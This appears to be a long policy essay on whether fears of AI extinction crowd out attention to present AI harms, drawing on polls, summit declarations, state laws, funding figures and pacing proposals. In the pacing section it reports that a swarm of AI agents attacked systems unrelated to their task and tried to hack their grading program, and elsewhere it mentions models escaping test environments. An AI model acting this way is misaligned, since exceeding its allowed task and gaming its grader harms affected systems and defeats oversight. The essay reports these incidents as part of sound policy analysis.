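Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations for the poor result. People avoid reminders of their own death, they underestimate exponential growth, and they respond less to dangers they can't connect with their own lives. The survey did not test these explanations against one another. A simpler explanation is that many people thought extinction unlikely.

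The ranking also has limitations. Each theme had only three messages, so one badly written message can make a whole theme look weak. This happened with mental health, where a message about a chatbot therapist pulled down the average, while the other two averaged about zero. People also only judged the messages and did not have to act on them. In focus groups, participants cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the danger with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

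The study's authors work for advocacy and campaigning organisations and want to mobilise the public to demand rules on AI. They believe that AI could cause extinction, so the low score for existential risk didn't match their own fears. But it supports the strategy they recommend, which is to win public backing for regulation by talking about jobs and children.

The message test doesn't show whether talk of extinction distracts people. An extinction message that persuades no one may leave other warnings just as effective, or it may make people less receptive to the next message about jobs. To find out, researchers could show some people a message about extinction and others a message unrelated to AI, then ask everyone to sign the same petition about children's safety. Fewer signatures from the first group would be evidence of distraction.

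The result makes one version of the hypothesis less likely, in which warnings of extinction are so gripping that they use up the public's energy for political action. A survey of 3,008 registered voters in May and June 2026 also suggests that this version is wrong. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports that 27% of respondents thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6% of all respondents named AI as one of their two most important issues. Fear of extinction could hardly have pushed present harms down most voters' lists of priorities at that point, because few voters ranked any AI issue near the top.

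### Polls after September 2026

In September 2026, warnings from Jacob Coxon and then from the heads of the largest laboratories reached a mass audience. This was far more exposure than five headlines, but almost everyone was exposed at once, so there is no control group. Polls can only compare people before and after, and other things also changed in those months.

The most useful comparison comes from Quinnipiac University, which asked the same question in March and September. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) reports that in March, 55% of Americans thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) puts the figure at 53% at the end of September. A two-point fall could be chance, and if the warnings had made people forget the harm AI does in ordinary life, the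 figure should have fallen further. But the question is broad, so a rise in concern about jobs could hide a fall in concern about bias.

In the September poll, 73% were also very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. When asked which worried them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents doing so by themselves. The first option includes some catastrophes, such as a terrorist attack with an AI-designed virus, so the question doesn't fully separate present harms from catastrophe. But the answers suggest that the much-publicised fear of AI escaping control had not displaced worries about how people use it.

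Other polls found both kinds of concern. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) describes a survey of 2,140 adults on 24–28 September, in which about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about the same share said this about protecting workers. One person can hold both concerns. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota quoted in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), was most worried about losing his job to self-driving trucks but also brought up the killer robots in *The Terminator*. However, the survey's participants rated each priority separately, so, like the Zurich experiments, it did not make them choose between the two.

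Worry about jobs was growing before September. Gallup (2026) found that 79% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next ten years, up from 73% in 2025. The rise was largest among people aged 18 to 29, from 62% to 75%.

YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals who worry that AI will end humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. Democrats had also become more worried than Republicans about AI's effect on employment, according to a June survey in a Pew Research Center report that Roser lists. This seems to be the opposite of what would be expected if fear of extinction strongly reduced concern about present harms.

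These trends don't prove that one fear increases the other. Liberals may have come to distrust AI companies, or the Trump administration's handling of them, and so become more worried about everything AI might do. The YouGov comparison also covers three years, so it can't show how much of the change came after the September warnings.

YouGov's panel also consists of people who signed up to take surveys, and results from such panels can be badly wrong. Roser excludes polls of this kind from his comparison and cites an extreme example, in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When Pew put the same question to a randomly recruited panel, only 3% agreed. The participants in the Zurich experiments had also signed up for a survey website. Relying on volunteers is a bigger problem for measuring how worried people are than for measuring the effect of the headlines,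 because Hoes and Gilardi compared volunteers with other volunteers.

British surveys are harder to compare over time. In June 2026 Britain's official statistics agency, ONS (2026), asked about AI's possible negative effects on people's lives. The most common answers included difficulty telling whether news was fake (81%), use of personal data without consent (77%) and a higher chance of cybercrime (63%). After the September warnings, YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI* still singled out privacy and trust. The two surveys show that worry about privacy remained prominent, but not whether it had risen or fallen, because they asked different questions.

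## Where have laws, money and official attention gone?

Voters may worry about fraud and privacy while their governments concentrate on the risk of extinction. If warnings of catastrophe distract institutions from present harms, we would expect summits, laws and budgets to have moved away from those harms since 2023.

Most of what institutions have done can be sorted by stated purpose. A measure counts as work on catastrophic risk if its main provisions concern mass deaths, damage in the billions or loss of control over AI. It counts as work on present harms if those provisions concern AI already in use, and as promotion of benefits if they fund, permit or encourage AI's use. Some measures belong under two headings. This sorting ignores enforcement, so a law that nobody enforces counts as much as one that police use every day.

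### Four summits

Governments have held four large AI summits since 2023. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) records what 28 countries and the EU agreed at the first. They called problems such as bias and privacy "critically important" and warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from frontier models, but their plan of action dealt only with frontier models.

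The documents from Seoul six months later treat safety, innovation and inclusivity as related goals. Australia's Department of Industry (2024) republished them in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit*. Ministers still described severe risks in detail, including AI that helps terrorists make chemical weapons or that evades human oversight. They hoped to propose thresholds for such risks before the next summit, in Paris.

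The Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), which governments prepared for Paris, has no such thresholds. The United States and Britain refused to sign it. CEPA, a policy institute in Washington, reports in *AI Summitry* that they argued the statement would slow innovation and did too little on security.

| Summit | Catastrophic risk | Present harms | Benefits |
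|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Main subject of the plan | Called urgent, but left to existing bodies | Welcomed in general terms |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Work on thresholds for severe risk | Privacy, accountability and remedies for harm | Two of the three goals |
| Paris, February 2025 | Brief praise for the earlier summits | Jobs, energy use, false information and market concentration | Main subject |
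| New Delhi, February 2026 | Absent | Retraining and energy use | Nearly the whole text |

The New Delhi declaration, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), does not contain the words "risk" or "safety", or mention bias, discrimination, privacy or fraud. Its section on security recommends voluntary measures led by industry, and most of the rest describes voluntary ways to spread AI and the skills to use it. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) describes a move from safety towards "diffusion, adoption, and development outcomes".

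Declarations are weak evidence of what governments do at home. Ninety countries endorsed the New Delhi text, including China, Iran, Russia and the United States, and a text they could all accept was bound to be vague. The host also chooses the theme, and the summits differed in size and character. Brookings' *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit* (2026) puts attendance at 100 at Bletchley, over 1,000 in Paris and 600,000 in New Delhi, where the summit had become more like a trade fair.

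The sequence is still useful for testing the distraction hypothesis. Bletchley fits it well, because governments called present harms urgent and then planned work on something else. Paris also fits, because some present harms returned to the agenda once catastrophe had nearly left it. But a year later most of those harms had been dropped again, and promotion of AI had taken the space once given to both present harms and catastrophe. Talk of extinction can't explain that change, because there was none in the text.

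### What American states passed

State laws are a better guide to priorities, because they bind people and there are enough of them to count. According to *2025 State of State AI Policy*, from the legislation tracker MultiState.ai, states enacted 144 AI laws in 2025, up from 99 the year before. The tracker's figures allow a rough sort by purpose:

| State AI laws enacted in 2025 | Number | Share | Main purpose |
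|---|---|---|---|
| Restrictions on deepfakes | 67 | 47% | Present harms |
| Other duties on developers and businesses | 26 | 18% | Mostly present harms |
| Duties on public bodies that use AI | 22 | 15% | Mostly present harms |
| No duties, such as study groups and permission to test driverless cars | 27 | 19% | Mostly benefits or research |
| Safety of frontier models | 2 | 1% | Catastrophic risk |

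On this count, about 80% of the laws dealt mainly with present harms. The exact share depends on what a tracker includes. *State Technology Policy Report 2025*, by Brennen, Mohammed and colleagues, counted 159 AI laws for the same year. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI 2025* (2025) found that most of the enacted bills it followed concerned governments' own use of AI or plans for investment. All three counts cover very different kinds of law, but none suggests that catastrophic risk dominates state lawmaking.

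Counts of laws don't reflect how much each law achieves. If 30 states ban the same kind of fake video, that adds 30 laws to the count, while a single Californian law adds only one, even though it can bind most of the leading American laboratories because they are based there. The totals are therefore a better measure of how widely legislators share a concern than of how well people are protected.

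Few recent state AI laws place specific duties on those who build or deploy AI. In *Patchwork or Consensus?*, Hayden (2026) examined 276 state laws from 2023 to 2025 for the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank that wants states to keep their power to regulate AI. Only 33 of the laws, or 12%, imposed such duties. By subject, 82 dealt with deepfakes, 69 with consumer protection, 46 with education and 43 with budgets, and a law could fall into more than one group.

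Many of the other laws punish individuals who misuse AI. In Minnesota, for example, a candidate whose campaign breaks the rules on deepfakes must give up the nomination or the office. Such laws address real harm, but they do little about the warehouse software and welfare systems that usually concern critics of doomsday framing.

### Children gained protection and job applicants lost it

States had enacted another 109 AI laws by 1 July 2026, according to *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026). Fourteen regulated companion chatbots or something similar, eight in Republican-run states and six in Democratic-run ones. Most built on 2025 laws in California and New York, which require operators to tell users that the chatbot isn't human and to address risks such as self-harm. At least six more laws limited health insurers' use of AI.

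Laws against AI discrimination fared much worse. In 2024 Colorado passed a broad law that required developers and users of AI to guard against discrimination in high-stakes decisions, such as hiring. Legislators delayed the law, then cut it back severely in 2026. Dozens of comparable bills in other states all failed in 2025. Brennen calls the result a "near total collapse" of broad protection. Narrower laws survive, including one in Illinois that forbids employers to use AI that discriminates by race, even indirectly through an applicant's postcode.

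This is the strongest sign of neglect in the state figures, and it came just as the first frontier laws passed, but there are better explanations than distraction. Brennen and colleagues attribute it partly to the Trump administration's hostility to diversity programmes. Hayden reports that Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, had asked legislators to rework the law so that it would not "hamper development and expansion of new technologies", which is an argument about growth rather than extinction.

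Federal pressure may also have affected which harms legislators chose to address. In December 2025 President Trump created a task force to challenge state AI laws that were more than "minimally burdensome", but his order exempted rules on child safety. Brennen thinks this may have encouraged states to concentrate on children. By July 2026 only 29 states had passed an AI law that year, compared with 39 by the same point in 2025, although some legislatures don't meet in even-numbered years.

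### The laws on catastrophe

A year after vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53. It requires large frontier developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk and to report serious safety incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. Its threshold for a catastrophe is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. That is far below the threshold of a million deaths or $100 billion used in the survey of 272 experts, so a law on "catastrophic risk" may apply to disasters far short of human extinction.

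New York's RAISE Act, which followed in December 2025, is similar but requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours. Legislators first passed a version that would also have banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought it closer to California's law. Illinois became the third state with such a law when its governor signed it on 6 July 2026 (WGLT, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026). The Illinois law added the yearly outside audit. Connecticut adopted only the whistleblower protection.

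The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) sums up the approach of California, New York and Illinois as transparency, safety plans and incident reports, and calls mandatory transparency the right place to start. These laws require less of a company than approval before release would. A person who makes a sexual deepfake can go to prison in many states, but a frontier developer mainly has to write down its precautions and follow them, so both camps can complain that the law is weak.

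The legal paper *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which argues for an international duty to regulate AI, complained that the risk of extinction was being neglected too. It said that existing US state laws dealt with privacy, deepfakes and discrimination but ignored the threat to humanity's existence, and that the EU's AI Act did not confront extinction directly. This was fair to the states in March 2025, six months before SB 53, but less fair to the AI Act, which requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess "systemic risks".

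### Congress, Brussels and the Federal Trade Commission

Congress has passed one major law directly about AI, and it addresses a present harm. The Take It Down Act of May 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, as the law firm Loeb & Loeb explains in *States Forging Ahead With New AI Laws Despite Federal Opposition* (2026).

The EU acted on the same harm in 2026. Since 2 December, its AI Act has banned "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes, and AI systems for making child sexual abuse material, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). Legislators added the ban through the Digital Omnibus, an amendment that also postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems. People refused a loan by a faulty program must therefore wait at least another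 year for the new duties to apply. The stated reason for the delay was unfinished standards, not concern about extinction.

Enforcement is harder to classify. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reported that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

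The FTC is using a consumer protection power to investigate incidents that may be relevant to catastrophic risk. If a company promised that its safeguards worked and they didn't, the promise could be deceptive whether the failure exposed someone's messages or let a model escape from its test environment. But the FTC's demand for documents doesn't establish that anyone broke the law, and it is too early to tell which kind of harm the agency will pursue.

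### Does long-term risk get "outsized resources"?

Loi and colleagues, writing for AlgorithmWatch, claim that two schools of thought receive "outsized resources": longtermism, which gives great weight to the distant future, and effective altruism, a movement that tries to calculate how to do the most good. Their main figure is the $336 million that Open Philanthropy, a large American foundation with roots in effective altruism, had given to AI safety research. It comes from a 2023 overview and is a running total, not a yearly budget.

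They don't set that figure beside what anyone spends on present harms. Other published sums allow a rough comparison, though they cover different periods and mix money already spent with promises:

| Source of money | Main purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | Catastrophic risk | $336 million in total by 2023 |
| Britain's AI Safety Institute | Mostly catastrophic risk | £100 million to start, in 2023 |
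| Humanity AI, a group of American foundations | Mostly present harms, such as effects on work and democracy | $500 million over five years, announced in 2025 |
| The EU's Apply AI strategy | Use of AI by industry and public services | About €1 billion, announced in 2025 |
| Investment plans for France at the Paris summit | Computing power and industry | €109 billion |
| Investment plans at the New Delhi summit | Computing power and industry | $200 billion |

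The French figure comes from CEPA, and the Indian one from Nolan (2026), in *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*. Most of this money is private investment made for profit, so investors could not simply have given it to a civil rights group or a safety laboratory instead. Still, both kinds of charitable spending are small next to the money for building and selling AI.

Long-term risk may well have received more than its share of philanthropy around 2023, but the figures don't establish that it did, and they certainly don't establish that it does now. Selective comparisons could support almost any conclusion. Open Philanthropy's total is about 250 times the $1.33 million that the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League in 2023, but that compares a whole programme with a single grant. Humanity AI plans to spend about $100 million a year, and Anthropic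 has promised $350 million for economic research and fellowships, slightly more than Open Philanthropy's total.

Money is also difficult to sort by the type of risk it addresses, as Britain's testing institute shows. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) interprets the new name, along with the EU's retreat from a planned law on AI liability, as a sign that governments were putting innovation first. The institute kept its work on weapons and loss of control but gained a team to study crime, including fraud and child abuse images, so some of its budget now goes to present harms.

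Loi and colleagues have better evidence about access to officials. A fellowship paid for by Open Philanthropy placed an adviser with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022, and Heinrich was later one of four senators who ran nine forums on AI policy for the whole Senate. The fellowship was a route to influence, but only one of the forums had "doomsday scenarios" in its title, and others dealt with jobs, elections and privacy.

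### Why spending alone can't show neglect

A problem is neglected if more money would do a lot of good and nobody provides it. Suppose a foundation gives $90 million to prevent catastrophe and $10 million to check automated benefit decisions. The checking gets a tenth of the money, but it is neglected only if more checks would be useful, as they would be if half the wrongful decisions still went unnoticed because there were too few checkers.

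A government could find out which is true of benefit decisions by reviewing a random sample. It can't do this for catastrophe, because the value of a safety programme depends on how likely extinction is. People who disagree widely about that likelihood will also disagree about whether a given budget is too large.

Totals for "AI safety" and "AI ethics" understate what societies spend on present harms, because some of that spending is recorded in other budgets. Nobody knows how large the gap is. When police investigate a fraud committed with a cloned voice, a tribunal cancels a false debt or a hospital tests a sepsis tool, the cost appears in that institution's budget, not under AI. Research on controlling superintelligence has no older budget, so nearly all of it counts as AI spending.

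### Officials far from the laboratories

Most governments don't have a frontier laboratory to regulate, and their officials see the dispute differently. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (Iluobe and Selvan, 2026) examines 35 speeches and statements from ten African governments and the African Union, and the AI strategies of 13 countries and the Union itself. It rates each document's emphasis on development and on safety, which includes ethics and rules for responsible use.

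| Emphasis in the 14 strategies | Development | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| High | 14 | 2 (Morocco and Nigeria) |
| Medium to high | 0 | 5 |
| Medium | 0 | 1 |
| Low | 0 | 6 |

The dangers that the strategies did discuss were nearly always current ones, such as disinformation, privacy, bias and job losses. They rarely mentioned advanced AI escaping human control or the concentration of power in a few companies or countries. Kenya's strategy was a partial exception because it raised concerns about the power of technology platforms.

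The ratings depend on the two researchers' judgement, and official documents may not match what governments do. Ethiopia's strategy, for example, scored medium to high on safety, but the country's speeches scored low. Prime Minister Abiy Ahmed said, "Our slumber worries me more than AI".

Iluobe and Selvan found that six strategies paid little attention to safety of any kind. One explanation is that safety is a luxury for countries short of hospitals and electricity. They think this is only partly right, because some of the harm has already happened. During Kenya's 2022 election, altered audio clips and automated accounts helped inflame ethnic tensions. Their findings also count against the distraction hypothesis, since the strategies barely mention extinction, so fear of it can't have caused the neglect. Hopes for economic growth are a more likely cause.

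The best evidence on individual officials is older and comes from American towns and counties. *Local US officials’ views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of 524 elected local officials in spring 2022 and 504 in May and June 2023. Most expected AI to increase surveillance, misinformation and political polarisation over the following decades, and most expected it to harm jobs and worsen inequality. They were much less certain about discrimination and the chance of war between great powers.

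The second survey was under way when the 22-word statement on extinction appeared, and by then support for regulating AI had risen, reaching a majority among Republicans. Most local officials also favoured policies on data privacy, unemployment and the fairness of AI systems, although they strongly opposed a basic income. ChatGPT had come out between the two surveys, so the rise can't be credited to the warnings. But it suggests that the first months of prominent talk about extinction didn't discourage local officials from regulating AI.

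A more practical obstacle was that many felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI and didn't expect to have to make any in the next few years. Whatever its views on superintelligence, a council that can't judge a supplier's claims will struggle to protect residents from a faulty welfare program.

### Crowding out, joint growth or a preference for speed

The states with frontier laws have done more than most about deepfakes, chatbots and hiring. They should have done less if concern about catastrophe crowded out work on present harms. By MultiState.ai's count, California has taken 38 major actions on AI, more than any other state, and Illinois and New York have taken 15 each, close behind Texas. California and New York passed their chatbot laws in the same year as their frontier laws.

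This suggests that concern about the two kinds of harm rises together. But large states run by Democrats tend to regulate more of everything, so the pattern doesn't show that frontier AI laws helped the other laws pass. A critic could also point out that in autumn 2025 Newsom signed SB 53 and vetoed a bill to limit employers' use of software to discipline and dismiss workers. He objected that the bill was too broad. Nobody can tell from a count of laws whether he would have signed it in a year without a debate about catastrophe.

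Officials who wanted rapid growth gave little room to either concern at the summits, in the African strategies and in the Trump administration's campaign against state laws, though some made an exception for children. Attention to the two concerns therefore did not grow together in these cases. But the administration restricted frontier models in June 2026, which showed that a government committed to speed will still intervene when a danger seems immediate.

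The record therefore fits different explanations in different places. Concern about catastrophic risk plausibly crowded out present harms at Bletchley, and perhaps in philanthropy in the early 2020s. The record in the most active American states fits attention to both growing together, and a preference for speed fits most of the rest. Broad protection against discrimination is the clearest case of safeguards against a present harm losing ground, and the people who weakened it were mostly worried about business and federal pressure.

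## Can the same institutions secure benefits and guard against catastrophe?

Some institutions can both secure AI's benefits and guard against catastrophe, while others force governments to choose between these aims. An office that collects reports of AI failures could warn hospitals about a faulty diagnostic tool and the security services about a model that had escaped from a test. Requiring a licence to build powerful models might prevent a disaster, but it might also leave useful AI in the hands of a few companies.

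### Resilience or nonproliferation

Narayanan and Kapoor make the fullest case for resilience in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They draw on the legal scholars Gary Marchant and Yvonne Stevens, who described four ways to govern a new technology: analysing its risks in advance, taking precautions, making companies liable for harm, and building resilience. Marchant and Stevens argued that methods which depend on knowing the risks beforehand suit AI badly. Liability works better, but victims may struggle to prove what harmed them, and fear of lawsuits can discourage useful products. Resilience means preparing early so that a shock does less damage, even if nobody foresaw it.

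Narayanan and Kapoor sort resilience policies into four groups. They call the policies in the first three rows of this table no-regret:

| Group | Examples | Effect if AI becomes hard to control |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthening society in general | A free press, fair labour markets | Helps |
| Building knowledge and skills | Research on risks, transparency rules, technical experts in government, international cooperation | Helps |
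| Direct protection | Early warning systems, reports of AI failures, protection for whistleblowers and researchers, AI tools for defenders | Helps |
| Spreading AI and the power over it | Open models, competition between developers, several regulators instead of one | May make control harder |

A no-regret policy would be worth having in either future, though it still costs money. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to pursue the policies in the last row too, but cautiously, and to be ready to change course.

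Nonproliferation includes export controls on chips, licences for developers and bans on open models. It is appealing because a government can watch a handful of companies more easily than thousands. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that governments could enforce it for long. Many organisations already know how to build capable models, training keeps getting cheaper, and criminals can ignore a licensing rule. Governments would need increasingly intrusive surveillance to keep the limits working.

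They also think that restriction makes a society brittle. In the 2000s, computer worms spread widely because so many computers ran Microsoft Windows and shared its flaws. If most AI products relied on one or two models, a single flaw could affect them all. A government that had counted on keeping a model secret would have few other defences if someone stole it. And if only a few companies had powerful models, only their staff could study those models closely enough to find the dangers.

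A hypothetical example shows when this argument works. Ten hospitals each rely on an AI model, and each model has a 5% chance of a serious security failure each year.

| | All ten use one model | Each uses a different model |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of hospitals affected | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chance that all ten fail together | 5% | About one in 10 trillion |
| Chance that at least one model fails | 5% | 40% |

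A variety of models is far safer than a single one if the main danger is that every hospital fails at once. But if the danger is that a model helps a terrorist make a contagious virus, one failure is enough, and ten models give the terrorist eight times the chance that one does. People who fear misuse by large numbers of ordinary criminals tend to think of the first danger, while people who fear a single disaster think of the second. The example also assumes that the models fail independently. Models that share training data or methods could fail together, so variety would protect the hospitals less.

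Narayanan and Kapoor propose countering bioterrorism by guarding the materials and equipment, since information about biological weapons is already online. Those defences would work whether or not a terrorist had used AI. But they would need to be much stronger if AI greatly increased the number of people able to make such a weapon.

### A table of regret

Narayanan and Kapoor reject cost-benefit calculations that rely on guessed probabilities of catastrophe. Decision theorists have a method that needs no probabilities. A policy's regret in a given future is how much worse its outcome is than that of the best policy for that future. A cautious government can work out each policy's largest regret across the possible futures and choose the policy with the smallest.

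The costs below are invented. "Resilience" here includes open models, since the no-regret policies could accompany any of the three choices.

| Policy | Cost if AI stays controllable | Cost if AI becomes hard to control | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resilience | 10 (regret 0) | 100 (regret 60) | 60 |
| Restricted access | 50 (regret 40) | 60 (regret 20) | 40 |
| Slower development | 30 (regret 20) | 40 (regret 0) | 20 |

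Resilience has few drawbacks if AI stays controllable, because people get the benefits and can repair most of the damage, but it leaves dangerous models widespread if AI becomes hard to control. Restricting access raises prices and concentrates power whether or not AI stays controllable. Slower development delays the benefits but gives researchers time to make AI safe.

With these numbers, slower development has the smallest worst regret. Changing one assumption at a time can change the answer:

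| Changed assumption | Resilience | Restricted access | Slower development | Smallest worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 40 | 20 | Slower development |
| Rivals ignore the limits, so if AI is hard to control, restriction costs 130 and slowing down costs 120 | 0 | 40 | 20 | Resilience |
| Defences work well, so resilience costs only 50 if AI is hard to control | 10 | 40 | 20 | Resilience |
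| Delay holds up many cures, so slowing down costs 80 if AI stays controllable | 60 | 40 | 70 | Restricted access |

The result therefore depends on whether rivals would comply, how well defences would work and how much would be lost by delaying. Narayanan and Kapoor would also dispute the starting figure for restricted access, because they think restricting access might make a catastrophe more likely.

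A government willing to use probabilities can compare average costs instead. If the chance that AI becomes hard to control is *p*, resilience costs 10 + 90*p* on average and slower development costs 30 + 10*p*. The two are equal when *p* is 25%, and above that slower development costs less on average. If uncontrolled AI would cost 1,000 under resilience instead of 100, the break-even point falls to about 2%. People using the method of regret don't have to agree on how likely a catastrophe is, but they still have to agree on how bad one would be.

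### The case for slowing down

Staff at the companies building frontier models argued for slower development in *Pacing the Frontier*, their letter to the US government. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reported on 28 July that the signatories included employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. They argued that using AI to do AI research might speed up progress until people could no longer understand or control the results. No company or country wants to slow down alone, because its rivals would overtake it. The signatories therefore wanted tools that would let everyone slow down together, but did not say what those tools should be.

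In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) explains that pacing AI development means choosing a speed that security and institutions can keep up with, whereas a pause stops development and later restarts it. Leicht finds pacing attractive but complains that nobody has settled what it would involve in practice, so its opponents attack things its supporters don't want.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic has given two reasons for acting now: AI is increasingly helping to build its successors, and over the summer a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that was grading them. The damage was small, but Amodei feared in September that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He thinks a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023,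 when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about how powerful ones fail. Now, he argues, even an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the danger.

In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out what a law should contain:

- A company would assess the risks whenever it began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
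- Government agencies, or outside organisations that they license, would test the models.
- Independent evaluators would work inside each company, with roughly the access that employees have.
- The government could block the training, internal use or release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk, following a defined procedure.
- For an initial 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve the abilities of future ones. An agency could lengthen the wait.

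The power to block training goes furthest. Michael Parekh, a former Goldman Sachs analyst, describes it in the newsletter *Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (2026) as close to a "license to train". Amodei had also considered capping the computing power companies use for AI research, but he now prefers to block models that become dangerously capable without matching safeguards, because that rewards companies for making their models safer.

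These proposals are much stricter than the ones Amodei made in January, when he wanted governments to begin with transparency laws. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* called that approach too timid for someone who expected powerful AI within a year or two. California had taken nearly three years after ChatGPT's release to pass a fairly light transparency law. The November plan answers much of that criticism, but Congress has not enacted any of the plan.

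### What delay would cost, and whether rivals would comply

The waiting period would delay AI's benefits less than its name suggests. A hospital could use a new model immediately, because the wait would apply only to building the next one. The law would also have to stop a rival laboratory from buying access and using the model for its own research. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, a response from the AI Futures Project, estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI able to do nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. Both figures are midpoints of very wide ranges.

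If advanced AI would save a million lives a year, delaying it by four months would result in about 333,000 deaths that it could have prevented. The delay would still be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of human extinction by more than about 0.004 percentage points. Readers who think extinction is practically impossible will doubt that any delay could reduce the risk that much, while those who put the chance at several per cent will think such a small reduction is easy to achieve.

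If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that AI will spread slowly, delaying a new model would do less harm. Hospitals and firms would need decades to reorganise around AI and would spend years learning to use today's models, so a new one that arrived four months late would hardly affect them. Someone who believes that AI will transform medicine within a few years has more reason to worry about the benefits lost to delay. Narayanan and Kapoor's stronger objections to government control over training are that it would concentrate power and restrict people's freedom on disputed grounds.

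Many people who fear catastrophe think the proposed delays are far too short. Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days for its own models, while Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) links this gap to competitive pressure. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 km/h, and says that Anthropic has offered to slow down to 85. On his optimistic assumption that six more generations of models separate the start of rapid self-improvement from extremely capable AI, the 14-day waits would total 84 days.

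Anthropic also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Lifland estimates that this will delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continued. But slowing AI down was not the only purpose, and a short delay can help if people use it for a specific job. The Straits Times reports that the company moved staff to security work and fixed more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems.

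The most common objection to any slowdown is that rivals would ignore it. Around June 2026, Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that there was "zero chance" of a slowdown and that Elon Musk would never slow down. Musk endorsed Amodei's call in September, though a public endorsement commits him to little. In late September the laboratories signed a voluntary accord at the White House, but VandeHei and Allen point out that by December there were still no new laws and no real enforcement. According to Parekh, OpenAI's leaders have since proposed shared limits on how capable AI may become, with no role for the government in enforcing them.

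A law would solve much of this problem among American companies, and evaluators inside each laboratory could check that it was waiting. The problem is harder to solve with China. Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei believes the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to restrain China. Lifland agrees that a waiting period is a good first step, but thinks that making superintelligent AI safe will take many years, far longer than the American lead. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and seek an agreement with China, then resume slowly if China refuses.

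The two positions need different amounts of cooperation. Waiting periods that add a few months might use up part of a lead, but a country could adopt them alone. A delay of many years would work only if China joined and each side had some way to check on the other. The objection about rivals is therefore much stronger against a long slowdown than against Amodei's proposal.

### The release of Claude Mythos Preview

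In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public because the model was unusually good at hacking. The company gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and repair flaws in their own software. Supporters of nonproliferation would expect this to keep a dangerous tool from attackers, while supporters of resilience would welcome the help for defenders but worry about everyone left out.

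A sceptic could say that Anthropic exaggerated the model's abilities for publicity. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but could not tell how much better the model was at finding them in practice.

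Narayanan and Kapoor believe that AI that finds software flaws helps defenders more than attackers, because a company can search its own software and repair it first. They add that limiting access to such tools would be counterproductive unless this balance changed. A model that is much better at exploiting flaws, but not clearly better at finding them, could change that balance, at least until defenders have repaired the flaws that attackers already know about.

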